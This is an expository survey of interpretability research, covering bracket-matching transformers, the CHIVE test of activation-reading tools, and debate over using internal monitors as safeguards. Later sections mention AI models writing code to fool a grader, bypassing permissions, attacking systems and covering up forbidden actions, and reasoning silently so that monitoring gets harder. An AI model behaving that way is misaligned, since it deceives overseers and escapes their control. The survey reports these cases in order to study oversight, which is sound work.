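Huang and colleagues predicted individual answers from one model. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) predicted differences between models with nearly identical test scores. They trained 270 tiny transformers, with one to three layers, to judge whether strings of brackets are valid. A model can learn this from the training data in two ways:

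- **Counting.** A string is valid if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones.
- **Nesting.** A string is valid if, in addition, no bracket closes before it opens.

Every string in the training data satisfied both rules or neither, so all the models scored at least 99% on familiar strings. The researchers then tested them on strings for which the rules disagree. The string below is valid by counting, because it has three opening and three closing brackets, but invalid by nesting, because more brackets have closed than opened by the third symbol.

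| String | ( | ) | ) | ( | ( | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened minus closed so far | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Some models called all such strings valid, and others rejected nearly all. Test scores on familiar strings did not reveal this difference, much as in the invented example of twenty models with equal benchmark scores.

Li and colleagues looked for the difference in the models' attention on familiar strings. Some heads gave consistently more, or consistently less, attention to positions where the count was negative than to other positions. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on the new strings, but only 68% of the models that followed the rule had such a head.

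Whether this adds information depends on what else an evaluator knows. Three training settings also predicted each model's rule: the number of layers, the number of heads per layer, and the strength of weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero during training. On models held back from fitting, these settings reached an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.85 for the attention heads. That is partly because a third of the models had only one layer, and none of those learned the nesting rule or had such a head.

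The result reversed for models trained with a combination of layers and weight decay that the predictor hadn't seen. Predictions from the settings were then little better than guessing (0.54), while predictions from the heads reached 0.73. An evaluator who has seen many models trained in the same way may therefore not need to look inside a new one. This is common with tiny transformers but very rare with large language models, because developers train only a few at a time.

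A similar pattern appeared in 79 somewhat larger models, with about 19 million weights each, that turned English statements into questions. "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" should become a question that starts with "Does", but a model that simply moves the first auxiliary verb starts with "Doesn't". Attention heads that focused on the main verb's auxiliary predicted which models would get this right, with an AUROC of 0.76.

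### A head that works against the rule it predicts

Li and colleagues also tested whether the bracket heads help the models follow the nesting rule. They forced every head to spread its attention evenly, which removes any pattern, and retested the models on the new strings.

The effect of the ablation depended on the type of head. Some heads always attended more to positions where the count was negative, and models with these heads followed the nesting rule less after the ablation, as expected if the heads support the rule. Other heads switched between the two groups of positions depending on the count at the end of the string, and models with these heads followed the rule more after the ablation. The second type predicted use of the nesting rule about as well as the first, even though it seemed to work against the rule.

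This reversal appeared when the researchers classified heads by their behaviour on the new strings. When they instead used behaviour on familiar strings, as they had for prediction, ablating either type of head tended to weaken the nesting rule. The two classifications often disagree, because a quarter of the switching heads behaved differently on new strings. In the question task, ablating the relevant heads changed almost nothing. Li and colleagues therefore treat the reversal as proof that heads can predict a behaviour without causing it, but don't claim that this is usually the case.

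A part of a model can predict whether the model follows a rule without helping it do so, if both the part and the rule-following result from the same training. The researchers suggest that the switching heads may be a by-product of learning to nest, or may malfunction on unfamiliar strings. They compare their approach to genetic studies that have linked red hair to painkiller tolerance without showing that one causes the other.

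Their findings are a problem for maps based on ablation. Removing the attention patterns lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but substantially changed behaviour on new strings. The correlation between the two effects was 0.24. Someone who mapped these models using only familiar strings would have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered.

Huang and colleagues, by contrast, got their best predictions from parts that the model does use. The two results are compatible because they involve different kinds of prediction. Checking the steps that produce an answer helps predict whether one model will get a particular question right, while any detectable trace of a learned rule is enough to sort many models by that rule.

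### Explaining surprises in real conversations

Bracket strings and price ranges are much simpler than the situations in which developers want to use interpretability. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a test from natural behaviour, mostly in real user conversations. The test relies on an automated procedure called CHIVE, and the work came out of a research fellowship at Anthropic.

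CHIVE samples 30 responses from a model to each of many prompts, and a second model looks for surprising behaviour. An agent then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained a function that returns a random whole number from 2 to 11. It gave the wrong range, such as 2 to 9, in 26 of 30 responses. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min", which wrongly suggest the ends of the range. When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 responses.

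Each edit gives a claim known to be true or false, such as "renaming the inputs would change whether the model makes this mistake". The researchers counted a claim as true if the edit changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed it by at most 15. They left out edits with effects in between. The false claims were plausible, because each came from an idea the agent had thought worth testing.

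They then gave each claim to Claude Opus 4.8, along with the conversation, and asked how likely it was to be true. In one condition, Opus had only the conversation. In the others, it could also use one of three tools up to five times to read the activations of the model under study:

- **An activation oracle**, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- **A natural-language autoencoder**, which writes a description of the activation at a chosen word.
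- **A sparse autoencoder**, which lists the most active features at a chosen word, with a short label for each.

None of the tools improved the predictions, either for Gemma-3-27B or for the smaller Qwen3-8B. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 tune the prompts and settings for each tool overnight, but this made no difference.

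### Why the tools didn't help

Opus did use the tools' output. In the random-number case, the natural-language autoencoder described the model as "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which correctly pointed to the names. But such successes were offset by cases where a tool missed the relevant information or misled Opus.

The tools' output usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but Opus could normally see both in the conversation and needed the causal link between them. For claims where the edit did change the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly stated that link only 0.6% of the time. Otherwise, Opus had to guess at causes from which concepts appeared near which words.

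All three tools had done well in earlier tests, in which researchers trained a model to have a secret and an auditor tried to discover it. After such training, the model's activations tend to contain a concept that appears nowhere in the conversation, such as a secret word, and an auditor can look for it. The cause of a natural behaviour is often already in the prompt, so no concept looks out of place.

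Karvonen and colleagues also found little evidence that the tools are more useful for suggesting explanations than for choosing between them. They looked at four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data included prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the responses. In each case, Opus could suggest the same cause as the autoencoder from a description of the behaviour alone.

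Another experiment in the paper tested whether a model has useful information about itself that outsiders lack. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. They also trained each model to predict the other, using the same data the other had trained on. Each model predicted the other as well as it predicted itself. Training improved the predictions, but only to about the level that Opus reached by reading the conversation. Many of the remaining cases may be impossible to predict without running the edit, in which case no tool could have helped much.

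### What the null result covers

CHIVE tested tools that read activations, not functional maps. A map might show which neurons in Gemma matter for arithmetic, but that alone wouldn't show whether renaming an input would prevent an error. CHIVE's result is therefore weak evidence for or against maps.

The rules would also have excluded the main methods for drawing maps. Karvonen and colleagues banned changes to the prompt or the activations, because the right answer to each claim came from changing the prompt. Attribution patching needs the model's activations on an altered prompt, and anyone who runs the altered prompt can look at the response. Ablation changes the activations, as does Huang and colleagues' counterfactual simulation. Karvonen and colleagues accept that activations may not contain enough information about causes, and that the answer may require studying the weights or circuits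 instead.

In a blog post about the work, Karvonen and colleagues discuss its implications for Anthropic, which often uses these tools in its system cards. Most behaviours in the test were simple, such as coding mistakes, whereas the system cards cover more sophisticated ones, such as writing code to fool a grader. Models might represent these sophisticated behaviours more distinctly. The system cards also tend to include claims about what a model believed, such as that it saw bypassing its permissions as legitimate.

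Claims about what a model believes often imply claims about what caused its behaviour. Evidence that a model saw a bypass as legitimate is reassuring only if the model wouldn't have gone ahead otherwise. The researchers conclude that causal claims based on these tools are only suggestive. They also point out that most case studies in the system cards omit what someone could have concluded from the transcript alone, so readers can't tell how much the tools added.

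### Why the three results differ

Huang and colleagues knew which steps the model had to carry out and could test whether it had done so, whereas the tools in CHIVE produced general descriptions with no mechanism to compare them against. Huang and colleagues' own results also vary with how well the mechanism is known. On the Mary and John task, where researchers know the mechanism well, counterfactual simulation was almost perfect with Chinese names and much better than confidence. On MMLU, where they know little more than how the model selects an option, it was only slightly better than confidence with the misleading option and slightly worse on familiar questions.

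The questions were also much narrower than those in CHIVE. Li and colleagues predicted which of two main rules a model would follow, and Huang and colleagues predicted whether an answer was right. In CHIVE, the behaviour could be anything from a coding error to an oddly sad story, the cause could be any part of the prompt, and nobody has identified a mechanism for each of these possibilities.

Perhaps the biggest difference is the strength of the output-based method used for comparison. Huang and colleagues mainly used a confidence score, which reduces the model's output to a single number. CHIVE used one of the strongest models of its time, which read the whole conversation. If Opus 4.8 had judged the answers about price ranges, it could have worked out whether £6 is between £4 and £9. It would have caught nearly every error, leaving counterfactual simulation almost nothing to add. The comparison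 of NeuroCogMap with other ways of detecting bad answers also did not include a strong model reading the answers.

But an evaluator can't always rely on a stronger reader. There may not be one for the most capable models, and some answers are hard for anyone to check. Counterfactual simulation would be most valuable in these cases, but it needs a known mechanism, and researchers have so far worked out mechanisms mainly for tasks whose answers are easy to check. Predictions from benchmark profiles don't help either, because they depend on how demanding a question is, and changing dollars to pounds hardly affects that.

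### Standards for using interpretation as evaluation

The three experiments also bear on whether interpretability is ready to serve as a form of evaluation. In their position paper, Lee and colleagues tie each of their three standards to a use. If experiments could refute a claim about a mechanism, developers can use it to debug a model. If repeated analyses find the same mechanism, evaluators can use it to catch bad reasoning behind good answers. And if the claim predicts behaviour on new inputs, testers can find failures before users do. They grade four families of methods:

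| Method | Refutable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention patterns | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

Concept bottleneck models are networks that must base their answers on concepts that experts have labelled, such as features of an X-ray. The grades are broad judgements, and the experiments suggest that a method's grade depends on how researchers use it. Attention patterns get a "no" for prediction, yet Li and colleagues used them to predict behaviour on new data in two kinds of model. The team had a specific idea of what to look for and checked it on hundreds of models. Probes get a "maybe", which fits Huang and colleagues' finding that the same kind of probe worked on familiar questions but sometimes failed badly on altered ones.

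Lee and colleagues argue that reproducing a result can't show whether the neuron in their translation example detects doctors or men, so each interpretation has to be tested by its predictions. Huang and colleagues' method comes closest to meeting this standard, because it uses a specific mechanism to predict the effect of each copied value, and the model's answers can disprove those predictions.

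### Nanda and Lindsey on what to expect

Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to think that interpretability could make people highly confident that an advanced AI system wasn't deceiving them. He now doubts that either interpretability or behavioural testing can do this for systems far more capable than people. He also thinks critics of behavioural tests often overlook equally serious problems with interpretability. On this view, internal measurements are still useful as one imperfect safeguard among several, especially for the less capable systems that will come first.

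Whether it helps to combine safeguards depends on whether they fail in different situations. Suppose a behavioural test and an internal monitor each miss 20% of problems. If their misses are independent, using both leaves only 4% undetected (0.2 × 0.2), but if they miss the same problems, the second safeguard adds nothing. CHIVE is one of the few direct tests of this, and its results looked more like the second case for the tools and questions it covered.

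Nanda's team has changed its own work accordingly. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which Nanda wrote with seven colleagues, describes a move from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on problems where the team can measure its progress. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) recommended judging methods on objective tasks that stand in for real safety goals. One of Nanda's examples was Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model's awareness of being tested, where simply adding a direction to the activations worked better than more complex methods. CHIVE, which came out the following year, is the kind of objective task Nanda recommended, and the tools did badly on it.

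At Anthropic, Lindsey is more hopeful about reading activations, mainly because models are getting harder to monitor through their written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, activation-reading tools that add nothing today could become useful even if they don't improve.

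That argument is plausible, but CHIVE raises a problem for part of it. Lindsey's team now investigates incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. According to Lindsey, such investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" or which features of the situation led to its decision. The tools in CHIVE didn't help to answer a question very similar to the second of these. Karvonen and colleagues repeated their test on a model that reasons in writing before it answers, and again found no improvement. Nobody has yet reported the same test on a model that does most of its reasoning silently, which is where the tools should begin to help if Lindsey is right.
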